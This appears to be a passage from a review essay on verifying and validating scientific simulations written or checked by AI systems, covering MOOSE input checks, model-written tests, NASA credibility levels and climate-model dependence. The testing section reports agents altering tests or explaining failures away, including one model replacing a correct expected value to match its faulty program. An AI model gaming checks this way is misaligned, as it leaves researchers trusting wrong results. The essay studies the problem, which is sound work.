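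The check requires no simulation, because each object in a MOOSE input file adds one known term to the equations. In a model of water seeping through rock, for example, one object adds the term for flow driven by pressure, and two others fix the pressure at the left and right edges. If the file sets no condition at the top and bottom, MOOSE treats them as sealed. An input that omits a leaking edge will run without an error and simulate that edge as sealed.

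Song and colleagues made a table that matches each type of object to its mathematical term. Their program, the verifier, uses the table to reconstruct the equations, coefficients, boundary conditions and starting conditions. It then compares each item with the reference, without using a language model, and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If an object is missing from the table, the result is unresolved, so the verifier never accepts an input that it could only partly interpret.

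They also tested the verifier by altering the expert inputs. They made 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two that add up to it, and the verifier accepted all of them. A simpler comparison of the files' objects and values would have flagged 742 of these. They then made 1,313 changes that altered the physics, such as deleting a term or reversing a sign. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286, marked 9 as unresolved, and could not reconstruct an equation for the other 18.

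This is strong evidence that the verifier works within its range. However, it does not check whether the grid is fine enough, and it would flag a correct input in different units. It also depends on the expert references, 34 of which Song and colleagues had to correct during the project. They expect the approach to work for other languages that state equations term by term, but in the merger example the equations are spread over 30,000 lines of ordinary code that does not list their terms. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* mentions a partly automated attempt to connect ordinary code to its numerical method and then to the original equation, an approach that would be much more widely useful.

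The error rates probably overstate how often a current AI scientist would make these mistakes. The models had one call and could not run the input or look anything up, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. Newer models did not clearly do better under similar settings. Among the inputs that ran, 68% of GPT-6 Sol's and 30% of GPT-6.1 Terra's encoded a different problem from the intended one. OpenAI's newer models also had reasoning turned off, so these figures show little about how well they perform with it on.

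Better tools greatly increase the number of inputs that run. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gave a model access to documentation, syntax checks and the simulator. On a different set of 200 requests, the share of GPT-5.2's inputs that ran rose from 5% to 89.5%. But an agent that stops at the first successful run may have simulated the wrong problem, so Li and colleagues also tried ten problems with manufactured solutions. All ten inputs appeared to match the request, and eight ran and came within the allowed error. The tests used only one grid per problem and a fixed error limit, so a small mistake in a coefficient could have passed.

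### When the specification is wrong

In ordinary use, there is no expert reference. Song and colleagues had seven models write down the equations they thought the request described, produce an input, and then revise the input once. In one version, the model compared its input with its written equations before revising. In another, it received the verifier's list of differences between the input and those equations.

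The verifier's list helped some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna did worse with it than with their own review because their written equations contained mistakes. The verifier correctly reported that the input disagreed with the equations, and the model changed a correct input to match the wrong equations. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which the list made GPT-5.4 mini's input worse.

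To test this explanation, Song and colleagues corrected the three models' specifications in stages. The verifier helped more as they corrected more mistakes, and once they had fixed all the correctable ones, it outperformed self-review for all three models. The pattern was consistent, but the differences were modest, at most about five percentage points in the weighted share of checks passed.

A scientist with little time should check the specification first. For a merger simulation with 30,000 lines of code, the equations, boundary conditions and starting conditions might fill only a few pages. The formal statement of a Lean proof needs the same check, but Lean then checks the proof itself, whereas a simulation still needs well-chosen tests.

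### Do models write tests that detect faults?

AI scientists increasingly write their own tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) measured how good these tests are on 17 tasks in structural mechanics, such as computing how a plate bends or how a metal bar deforms permanently. Fifteen models separately wrote programs and tests for the tasks. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every faulty one the researchers had prepared for it.

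How often a model writes correct programs is a poor guide to how far to trust its tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest programming score, with correct programs in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra led in testing with 82.6%, and its programs were correct 82.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna came third in testing with 74.3%, although it wrote correct programs in only 54.1% of attempts.

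In a further experiment, six models could run and revise their programs before submitting them. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 submissions that were wrong even though the models had been free to test them. AI judges classified what had gone wrong with the testing, and a submission could have several problems:

| Problem with the agent's own testing | Share of the 249 wrong submissions |
|---|---|
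| Tests left out important cases | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% |
| Test and program shared a mistake | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test, or explained the failure away | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the program after testing | 6.0% |
| Test was too lenient to detect real errors | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In another task, Kimi K3 got a property of the material wrong and used the same error to calculate the expected answers. It also once replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty program. The judges' labels often differed, and a fourth model settled 145 of the 249 cases, so the percentages are approximate. A reader can still look for the two most common problems in a test file without understanding every line of the program.

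Having one model write the program and another test it seems to help. In Hamdi and colleagues' setup, the tester wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code, and also decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Fable 5.1 as tester, the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%. Working alone in a single attempt each time, Astra had reached 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation and being able to run code, since the researchers did not compare the pair with a single agent on the same budget.

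One of these runs shows why matching a single exact solution is not enough. With the roles reversed, Fable's first program for a stretching rubber-like material matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra then tried other loads and shapes, and the program failed. One test moved the object's whole edge sideways by the same amount, which should move the interior by that amount too, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

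Even so, 16 of the 170 programs (about 9%) that a tester model approved in these experiments were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues could count the wrong programs only because they had correct ones to compare them with, and nobody has a correct program to compare with a new merger code.

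## Validating a model against the world

A simulation of merging stars can solve its equations accurately and still give wrong results for real stars. *Validation* means checking how well a model matches the real world for a stated use. The use matters because a simulation could be accurate enough to show that mergers eject gas but too crude to show which elements the gas contains.

*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) recommends that modellers state a model's purpose, the performance it needs and the conditions it applies to before they test it. According to Rykiel, the most common problem with ecological models is that modellers don't state these criteria. In the bird example, a usable criterion might be that the model predicts next year's count in each district to within 20%, as long as farming practices stay roughly the same. If farmers switch to a new insecticide, researchers have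 to validate the model again, although the earlier validation still holds for the old conditions.

### Calibration and prediction

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the term *domain of validation* for the range of inputs over which a model's results agree well enough with observations. Each output can have its own range. For example, a climate simulation may reproduce temperature over most of the globe but rainfall over much less of it.

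Researchers are extrapolating when they use a model under conditions where it has not been validated. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* (Calder, Fryxell and colleagues) follows an engineering convention that reserves the word "prediction" for this case. In this sense, an emulator's rainfall forecast for a world 3°C warmer is a prediction, however well the emulator reproduces past climate.

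*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters so that it agrees better with data. It is often necessary, but agreement with the data used for calibration is much weaker evidence than agreement with new data. Suppose that summer rainfall in the farming region has fallen by 5% since before industrialisation. Over the same period the world warmed by 1°C and industrial haze, which can also reduce rainfall, rose from 0 to 1 on some scale. Two models could both fit this record exactly:

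| | Effect of each 1°C of warming | Effect of each unit of haze | Change so far | Change at 3°C with no haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5% | none | −5% | −15% |
| Model B | −2% | −3% | −5% | −6% |

The record determines only the sum of the effects of warming and haze, so calibrating the models against it cannot show which model is right. Researchers would need a period in which warming and haze changed separately, such as a decade when clean-air laws reduced the haze while warming continued.

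A comparison can also be too easy to pass. At a minimum, NASA requires the uncertainty range of the simulated result to overlap that of the measurement, which is easy to achieve when the measurement is imprecise. Suppose the merger simulation gives 0.050 ± 0.005 solar masses of ejected gas, and astronomers infer 0.03 ± 0.02 from the light of a real merger. The ranges overlap, but so would they if the simulation had given 0.012 ± 0.005. An AI scientist that reports agreement with observations should therefore also report which results would have disagreed.

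### The argument that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. To them, "verifying" a model means showing that it is true, which takes much more than showing that a program solves its equations correctly. They would call a comparison with an exact solution "benchmarking".

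The argument starts from the claim that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the conclusion. Models of nature are open systems. A groundwater model requires a value for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists have measured this at only some points, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's cells. The measurements also rest on assumptions, as do astronomers' estimates of the mass of gas based on a merger's light.

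To compare a model with data, modellers have to rely on many supporting assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If the model disagrees with the data, the fault may lie in its main idea or in any of these assumptions, and there is often no simple way to tell which.

Agreement between a model's predictions and observations is also inconclusive, because different models can produce the same output, as models A and B do, and two errors within one model can cancel out. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. For example, if a correct model would mean that rainfall has fallen by 5%, observing that fall does not prove that the model is correct.

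Oreskes and colleagues also reject the common workaround of calibrating a model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. In practice, they write, the model usually does badly on the second half, the modellers adjust it again, and the test becomes part of the calibration. Even a model that fits all past data may fail in future. An error too small to notice over a few decades can become large over centuries, and the system itself may change.

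They conclude that observations can only *confirm* a model, by which they mean make it more probable. The degree of confirmation grows with the number and variety of observations that agree with the model. They also had a practical worry, because governments were using models to judge whether nuclear waste sites would be safe for a very long time, and the word "validated" suggested a certainty that the evidence could not provide. *Ground-water models* (1993) also complains that the word misleads the public, whatever caveats the modellers attach.

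Most of the premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion that validation is impossible follows only if validation means establishing truth. Rykiel replies that validating a model means showing it is acceptable for its intended use. On this view, researchers can validate a model's output, and the data behind it, but not its scientific theory. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) also defends validation "to some degree". It points out that scientists usually want to predict broad properties of a system, which may be possible even when the details are unpredictable. An ecologist can hope to predict the number of birds in a district without predicting where each one will nest.

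The disagreement is partly about a word, since Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can support a model to varying degrees. But their argument still applies to two kinds of claim that AI scientists are likely to make. The first is about causes. A model that treats insecticides as the cause might predict bird counts very well even if the real cause is hedge removal, and Rykiel agrees that good predictions do not require the right mechanism. The second is about conditions outside the tested range, such as the rainfall forecast.

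Further measurements can sometimes distinguish between models that fit the existing data equally well. Grosso and colleagues note that certain combinations of cosmological parameters produce nearly identical observations, so cosmologists need several independent kinds of measurement to tell them apart. Some other model might always fit all the measurements equally well, but such a model becomes harder to find as the measurements become more varied.

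AI has made the worry about split data more serious. A human modeller might look at the second half of the data and revise the model five times, while an agent could do so five hundred times in a night. Each revision it keeps for improving the test score fits the model a little more closely to the test data. Grosso and colleagues recommend that agents tune their analyses only on simulated data and use the real observations only for the final test. When tuning requires real data, researchers could keep some of the data where the agent cannot read it and score the finished model on it once.

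### Laboratory tests of an astrophysics code

Astronomers can reproduce some of a star's physics in a laboratory, though not the star itself. For example, Calder and colleagues compared the astrophysics code Flash with two laboratory experiments on how fluids mix.

In one experiment, ten beams of the Omega laser at the University of Rochester drove a shock through a small target made of copper, then plastic, then light foam. The setup imitates the shock that crosses the layers of an exploding star. The copper surface had ripples 200 micrometres apart, and the shock made them grow into spikes. In X-ray images, the spikes were 330 ± 25 micrometres long after 39.9 billionths of a second and 554 ± 25 micrometres long after 66.0 billionths.

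The simulated spikes agreed with both measurements to within the experimental error. Calder and colleagues also ran the simulation on six grids. Finer grids kept producing more small swirls, as is usual in turbulent flow, but the spike lengths on the second- and third-finest grids stayed within 5% of those on the finest.

This is good evidence, but not a pure test of the model. Calder and colleagues used a simple formula for how each material responds to pressure and chose its constants so that the simulated shock moved at about the measured speed. They also simulated a copper layer 85 micrometres thick, although the layers in the two real targets were 105 and 98 micrometres thick, and they left out the walls of the tube that held the target. Errors from some of these simplifications may have cancelled each other.

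The other experiment placed a heavy fluid on top of a light one. This arrangement is unstable, and bubbles of light fluid rise while spikes of heavy fluid sink. Researchers expect the mixed layer to grow roughly as

h = α A g t²

where h is the height of the bubbles or the depth of the spikes, g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is time, and A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The number α measures how fast the fluids mix.

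| | Experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| α for rising bubbles | 0.052 | 0.024 |
| α for sinking spikes | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The simulated fluids mixed about half as fast as the real ones, although pictures of the mixed layers looked very similar. An AI scientist that relied on the pictures would have missed the problem.

Calder and colleagues could not determine the cause. The experiment may have begun with small, unmeasured disturbances, which strongly affect the growth. The optical method used to observe the fluids may have distorted the result. The simulation and the experiment also used different densities and accelerations, so comparing them assumes that α is the same in both. Oreskes and colleagues describe this situation, in which a failed comparison does not show which assumption is wrong.

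The coarse grid may also have contributed to the mismatch with the experiment. In separate simulations with a single ripple, a reasonable estimate of the growth rate required about 25 grid points per ripple. Most ripples in the coarser of the two main simulations had only two to four. The finer simulation doubled the number of points per ripple, and its result was somewhat closer to the experiment. Each doubling requires about 16 times as much computing, so going from the finer simulation to 25 points per ripple would have required roughly 100 to 1,500 times as much.

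Calder and colleagues said the tests had increased their confidence in Flash, but they declined to call it validated, even for the laser experiment where it did well. The simulation of that experiment left out some of the physics, and the X-ray images were too blurred to show whether the small swirls were right. Both experiments tested only the part of Flash that computes how gas moves, not the parts that compute gravity or nuclear burning. The flow inside a star has a Reynolds number above a billion, which no laboratory can reach. Adding realistic viscosity and surface tension might improve the match with the experiments, but neither affects how gas moves in a star.

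A narrower claim would be that, once the constants are set, Flash gives the length of the copper spikes in this kind of experiment to within about 5–8%, the size of the measurement error. Readers can tell exactly what that claim covers. An AI scientist could run the same comparisons on a new merger code, probably in days, and report them in this form. It should fix and record its constants before the comparison, because the experimental results are public and an agent could easily tune its code to match them.

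### Test sites that are too close together

Ecologists often have plenty of data to compare a model against, but they can easily make the test too lenient. Nearby places tend to have similar soil, weather and history, a pattern called *spatial autocorrelation*. If ecologists randomly set aside a fifth of their forest plots for testing, most test plots will have a close neighbour in the training data. A machine-learning model can then score well by learning what each neighbourhood looks like, without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

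Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large this effect can be. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that estimates forest biomass, the mass of living trees, from satellite images and environmental data. Such maps matter for estimates of how much carbon forests store. A common score for them is

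R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. With a random split, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When Ploton and colleagues changed only the choice of test plots, keeping them far from the training plots, the model explained almost none.

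How hard the test should be depends on how far the mapped places are from the training data. If ecologists want to fill small gaps between evenly spread plots, every place on the map has a close neighbour in the data, and a random split gives a fair idea of the accuracy. To map a forest that nobody has surveyed, they need to test the model on plots about as far from its training data as that forest is. A useful report would give the typical distance from the mapped places to the nearest training plot, and the accuracy at that distance.

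A random split of neighbouring plots is an example of *leakage*, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and describes eight types. Some are obvious mistakes, such as having no separate test data or leaving copies of the same record in both the training and test sets. Others are easier to miss, such as choosing the input variables using all the data before splitting it, or using later data to "predict" earlier events.

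Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but were not substantially better once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. The 294 papers can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, because the survey collected known problems rather than sampling papers at random. Still, they show that competent researchers often make these mistakes, and an AI scientist that learned from published code may well repeat them.

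In the bird example, volunteers count along the same routes each year. If the AI scientist splits the counts at random, it may train on a route's counts for 2009 and 2011 and test on 2010, which the model can estimate by averaging the other two. Setting aside whole districts would test whether the model works in new places, and setting aside the last five years would test whether it can forecast. Both tests run on a laptop, so a checker can easily ask for them. But neither would separate the effect of insecticides from that of hedge removal if the two also occur together in the test data.

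### Where a learned component may be wrong

Many analyses use machine learning for only one step, and an error matters more in some steps than in others. In their review for VERaiPHY, an initiative to set standards for testing machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology, Grosso and colleagues distinguish a component that is merely inefficient from one that biases the result.

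A component that summarises raw data can discard useful information without making the conclusion wrong. If a program measures the shapes of galaxies with extra noise, cosmologists will learn less about dark energy from the same images, but their result will still be sound if they state the noise correctly. A program that suggests interesting objects can also make many bad suggestions without making the conclusion wrong, provided that researchers test them on other data. If they test a suggestion on the data that produced it, it will look stronger than it is, because the program picked it for standing out in that data.

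Emulators and other programs that generate simulated data need more care. Grosso and colleagues accept a biased program if researchers can measure the bias with data that they did not use in training, correct it, and include the remaining uncertainty in the final result. This approach fails if the program is wrong only in rare cases that the correction does not cover. It also fails if researchers train a second program on the uncorrected output, since the second program may amplify the error.

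Errors are most dangerous when their rate differs between the data used to test a model and the data used to support the claim. Suppose tests on quiet stars show that a program finds 60 of every 100 planets. Astronomers can then estimate the true number around such stars by dividing their count by 0.6. But if the program finds only 30 of every 100 planets around active stars, and the astronomers still divide by 0.6, they will report 50 planets for every 100 that exist. The program would still be acceptable for listing candidate planets, but not for estimating how common planets are.

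A checker can save time by examining a model closely only when the claim depends on it. In Bond's planet search, the program's details matter little to the claim that a particular star dims regularly, because checkers can confirm the dimming without the program. In the rainfall example, the emulator produces the reported number, so any bias in the emulator also biases that number. Grosso and colleagues would therefore require an estimate of the emulator's uncertainty. They also acknowledge that no procedure can fully test a method on situations that nobody has yet observed, which is where discoveries are most likely.

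### NASA's levels of evidence

Engineers have had to decide how much evidence a model needs before people rely on it. NASA first published its standard for models in 2008, in response to a 2004 report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The agency often builds one-of-a-kind spacecraft that it cannot test many times in flight, so it depends on models more than most industries do. Astronomers and climate scientists are in a similar position.

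The 2024 version describes eleven factors. Five concern the development of the model and six concern a particular use of it. Assessors give each factor a level, for example from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the strongest evidence, and the model has to meet every condition of a level to reach it. For validation, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | Evidence for validation |
|---|---|
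| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound and suits the problem |
| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements of a similar system |
| 3 | All important results agree with measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range |
| 4 | All results agree with measurements of the real system in its actual environment, over its full range |

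A strict assessor might give a merger code only level 1 for laboratory tests like those of Flash. The tests look like level 2 evidence, but at that level NASA also requires the tested conditions to fall within the real system's operating range, and the flow in a laboratory is much less turbulent than the flow in a star. Researchers can at least compare climate simulations with the real climate, but past weather does not cover a world 3°C warmer. This rules out level 4 and probably level 3 for the rainfall forecast.

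NASA also allows comparison with a more detailed model instead of measurements, but only if that model meets the conditions for the same level. An emulator that perfectly imitates a level 2 simulation therefore stays at level 2.

NASA warns against combining the levels into one score. An average would let thorough paperwork make up for a lack of observations. Even a single level can mislead someone who does not know its definition. For example, a model used outside its domain of validation can reach level 3 on the factor that compares the proposed use with earlier ones, if it still solves its equations accurately and the proposed use differs only slightly from those earlier uses.

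The amount of evidence NASA expects depends on the decision. Assessors rate how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how much the decision relies on the model, from negligible to controlling. A model is controlling when no other information is available from the real system, a similar system or another model. If a controlling model could lead to even moderate harm, NASA considers it a clear candidate for full compliance with the standard. If the model adds only a little to good observations, managers may decide how much of the standard to apply, even when the possible harm is catastrophic.

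Under this scheme, the rainfall emulator would need much stronger evidence if a government used it alone to decide where to build reservoirs than if an ecologist used it to choose a field site. This is a sensible way to direct scarce checking, but researchers rarely know who will use a published finding, so someone may have to assess it again when a decision depends on it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes more specialised standards. V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, V&V 20 fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 models of medical devices. V&V 40 borrows several ideas from NASA and also matches the evidence to the risk of the decision. NASA's standard covers every kind of model and the whole process from design to reporting, but it does not prescribe methods, so users also need a specialised guide. For the gas flow in a merger code, V&V 20 is probably the closest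 of the three, though it was not written for stars.

### What NASA expects of AI models

NASA (2026) added advice on AI to its handbook for applying the standard. The basic advice is to assess an AI model with much the same scope and intent as any other model that predicts how a real system will behave. Assessors need to know where the training data came from, how the developers chose to build and train the model, and how well it performs on data independent of its training data.

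According to the handbook, the training data are perhaps the most important evidence. Assessors should check that there are enough data to determine the model's parameters, that the data include unusual conditions as well as normal ones, and that they are not so clean that the model will fail on noisy measurements. Assessors should also look for coincidental patterns that the model might have learned. For the rainfall emulator, the question about unusual conditions is crucial, and one way to investigate it is to test a climate emulator on oceans warmer than those in its training data.

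NASA also warns that assessment may be difficult or impossible when the training data are secret, as they often are even for "open" models whose parameters anyone can download.

This advice fits the rainfall emulator well but an AI scientist less well. The handbook says assessors should consider how AI that automates part of the modelling work affects credibility, but it mostly leaves generative AI tools to other guidance. This gap may matter less than it seems, because if a language model writes a merger code, assessors can apply the ordinary standard to the code and its results without needing the language model's training data. They do need to know what the agent tried before the final version.

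### What an AI scientist could supply

An AI scientist could produce much of the evidence that NASA's factors call for. The table covers all eleven, with similar factors combined.

| Factor | What an AI scientist could supply | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree of the data used to build the model, and of the inputs to a run | A record that traces each value to its source | Evidence that the instruments or observers were reliable |
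| Verification | Tests with known solutions, and estimates of numerical error | An independent check that these are the intended equations |
| Validation | Comparisons with archives and published experiments | New observations where existing ones do not cover the use |
| Match between the proposed use and earlier uses | A comparison of the new inputs with the tested range | A history of successful uses, and a decision to accept any extrapolation |
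| Uncertainty | Many runs with the inputs varied within their likely ranges | Realistic ranges, and some estimate of the effect of missing physics |
| Robustness | Measurements of how much each parameter affects the result | Evidence that the real system is about as sensitive |
| Technical review, of the model and of its use | Files and explanations for the reviewers | Reviewers independent of the project, who at level 4 reproduce the evidence themselves |
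| Management, of development and of use | Logs and a complete history of versions | People who set the requirements and take responsibility for them |

AI could help most with robustness, because the work is repetitive and people often skip it. NASA's guideline for level 4 is to know the effect of more than half of the parameters, including nearly all of the most important ones, and of many combinations. If the merger code has 40 parameters, raising and lowering each one takes 80 runs. At a week per run, this would take about a year and a half on one supercomputer, but on the coarsest grid, at 40 minutes per run, it would take a little over two days. The agent could then repeat the few most important cases on a finer grid, in case the coarse one is misleading.

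More computing improves validation less than any other factor. An agent can search archives for overlooked comparisons and work out which new measurement would best distinguish two models that fit the existing data. For models A and B, that would be rainfall in a place where the haze has cleared, but someone still has to measure it and may first have to wait for the haze to clear.

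## What agreement between independent models shows

Researchers can compare two models with each other even when nobody can measure the quantity on which the models disagree. *Intercomparison* means running many models on the same prescribed experiment and comparing their outputs. It requires no new observations, so climate scientists can use it to study a world 3°C warmer, and astronomers can use it to study the inside of a star. Suppose thirty climate simulations all forecast drier summers for the farming region in the rainfall example. Their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, but the evidence is weaker if the simulations are likely to be wrong for the same reason.

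### Giving every model the same ocean

Two climate models may produce different rainfall because they treat clouds differently, or because one has a warmer ocean. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme set up in 1989, ruled out the second explanation. *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)* (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998) describes how each group ran its model of the atmosphere for the years 1979 to 1988 with the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, and with standard values for sunlight and carbon dioxide. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California collected about fifty variables from each model in a standard form, checked them and made them public.

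Chance could still have caused some of the differences, because weather is chaotic. A few groups therefore ran the same model several times from different starting conditions. Each model's runs had similar scores for sea-level pressure, but scores varied widely between models, so most of the variation came from the models' design.

Gates and colleagues found that the average of the 31 models matched the observed pattern of pressure and rainfall better than any single model did. But most of the models had too little cloud, and on average they made the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, too weak. Averaging cancelled the errors that differed between models but not the ones they shared.

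Researchers did not quickly fix the shared errors after finding them. When groups reran the experiment with ten revised models, only the error in cloud cover had fallen significantly, and the rainfall error had grown in some places.

The observations were not fully independent of the models either. For pressure and wind, Gates and colleagues used a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. Their main reanalysis came from the European weather centre, whose own climate model was among the best performers. When they switched to an American reanalysis, the European model's error in average pressure grew, and the error of a model related to the American reanalysis shrank. The main conclusions did not change, but a checker who compares a model with a reanalysis should find out whether that model is related to the one used in the reanalysis.

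### What CMIP makes checkable

AMIP could not test how the ocean responds to a changing atmosphere. Its successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), compares models that simulate both, along with ice and land. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, set out the current phase. Every participating model has to run a small set of experiments, and each one isolates a different kind of error:

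| Experiment | What each group simulates | What a comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere only | 1979–2021 with the observed sea temperatures and ice | Errors in the atmosphere, without errors from a simulated ocean |
| Control | Several centuries under the conditions of 1850 | Slow drift, and how much the climate varies by itself |
| Historical | 1850–2021 with the estimated emissions, eruptions and sunlight | Whether the model reproduces the changes on record |
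| Sudden increase | Carbon dioxide at four times its 1850 level from the start | How much the model eventually warms |
| Gradual increase | Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | How fast the model warms along the way |
| Fixed sea temperatures | Three 30-year runs with different levels of greenhouse gases and pollution | How strongly these substances disturb the energy balance before the ocean responds |

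The last experiment helps explain why models disagree. If one model warms more than another after carbon dioxide quadruples, the gas may trap more heat in that model, or the model may respond more strongly to the same heat. The fixed-temperature runs measure the trapped heat separately.

CMIP also supplies common inputs, such as the history of volcanic eruptions and land use. Without them, two groups might disagree about twentieth-century warming only because they had assumed different eruptions. But a mistake in a common input affects every model that uses it, and comparing the models will not reveal it.

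Common names, units and file formats allow one program to analyse every model's output. Modelling groups publish the output in an open archive, so an outsider can test a claim about thirty models without running any of them. An AI scientist could do this too. Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that modelling groups bear most of the burden, while the people who analyse the results get most of the credit.

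In previous phases of CMIP, each group evaluated its own model, often with its own methods, and the results were scattered across many papers. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) presents shared software that should make these evaluations faster and easier to compare. The software is designed to start when a group publishes new output, compare that output with standard observational datasets and post the results on a public website. It accepts only output that follows the naming and labelling rules. It does not rank the models, because the best model for sea ice may be a poor choice for rainfall.

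### How many models thirty models are worth

Suppose N models estimate the same quantity. Each model's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The covariance of two errors is then rσ². The variance of the average of all N estimates adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, and divides by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

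With *independent errors*, one model being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong, so r is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. For other values of r, the *effective number* of models is the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

With 30 models and r = 0.3, the effective number of independent models is 30 / 9.7, or about 3.1. Adding 70 more models of the same kind would raise it only to 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Adding one model whose errors are unrelated to the others' could raise it more than adding those 70.

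Researchers cannot see this problem in the spread of the results. Each model's error consists of a shared part, with variance rσ², and a part specific to that model, with variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part shifts every result by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the spread. Suppose the thirty rainfall forecasts average −15%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 5/√30, or about 0.9 points. If r is 0.3, the standard error is about 3.4 points, nearly four times as large.

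The formula is a simplification because some pairs of models are much more alike than others. The value of r also differs between quantities, and researchers can estimate it only where they know the models' errors. They can estimate it for rainfall since 1980, but for a world 3°C warmer they have to assume that the models will share errors to a similar degree.

### How closely climate models are related

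Climate models share errors, partly because they share code. Knutti and colleagues found in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) that most models in CMIP's fifth phase were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some had exchanged ideas and code with other models. The newer models agreed better with observations, so the borrowing may well have spread both good and bad components.

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, review several attempts to measure the effect. One approach groups models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall, and the groups largely match what researchers know about which models share components. Boé (2018) counted the components that pairs of models shared, such as an ocean or sea-ice model, and found that even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer.

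Similarity alone does not show that models are unreliable. All good climate models should obey the same laws of fluid motion and reproduce well-measured features of the climate. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence matters where observations leave room for error, as in the approximate formulas for clouds too small for the grid. Where two models share such a formula, they provide little more evidence than one. Even models with different formulas may share an error if their developers adjusted them to fit the same flawed observations.

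Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, built a family tree of climate models from their code. Eos reports that the tree covers 167 models, 114 of them from the third, fifth and sixth phases of CMIP. Kuma and colleagues focused on the code for atmospheric physics, which probably contributes most to the uncertainty about future warming. They found 12 main families, and models in the same family often behaved alike.

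Some model families have grown much larger. A table in Kuma, Bender and Jönsson's *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'* (2022) counts the versions of each family's models in the archive. One family had 3 versions in the third phase, 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth. If every version counts equally, the average can move towards that family's results without any new evidence about the climate.

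Nearly all the models may be wrong in the same way about the tropical Pacific. According to Dunne and colleagues, observations show enhanced warming in the west and slight cooling in the east, while the average model shows the opposite pattern. The observed trends there and in the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range of the sixth-phase models, or outside it. If thirty independent models were each as likely to be too high as too low, all of them would err in the same direction only about once in 500 million cases. Part of the mismatch could come from a natural swing in the climate, whose timing no model would be expected to reproduce. But the models may also underestimate how large such swings can be.

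### Models that warm too much

The sixth phase also contained a group of models that warmed too much. Climate scientists compare models by their *climate sensitivity*, roughly the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They usually estimate it from the experiment that suddenly quadruples the gas. Sensitivities ranged from about 2.1 to 4.7°C in the fifth phase and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in the sixth. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, concluded that the true value was very likely between 2 and 5°C. Its evidence included measured warming and the climates of the distant past.

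Zelinka and colleagues (2020) traced most of the increase to clouds. In many of the new models, low clouds outside the tropics thinned or shrank more as the world warmed, so they reflected less sunlight. Several of the most sensitive models had also warmed faster than the real world in recent decades. The IPCC therefore used observed warming and its own estimate of sensitivity, along with the models, to forecast global temperature, instead of taking a simple average of the models as it had in earlier reports.

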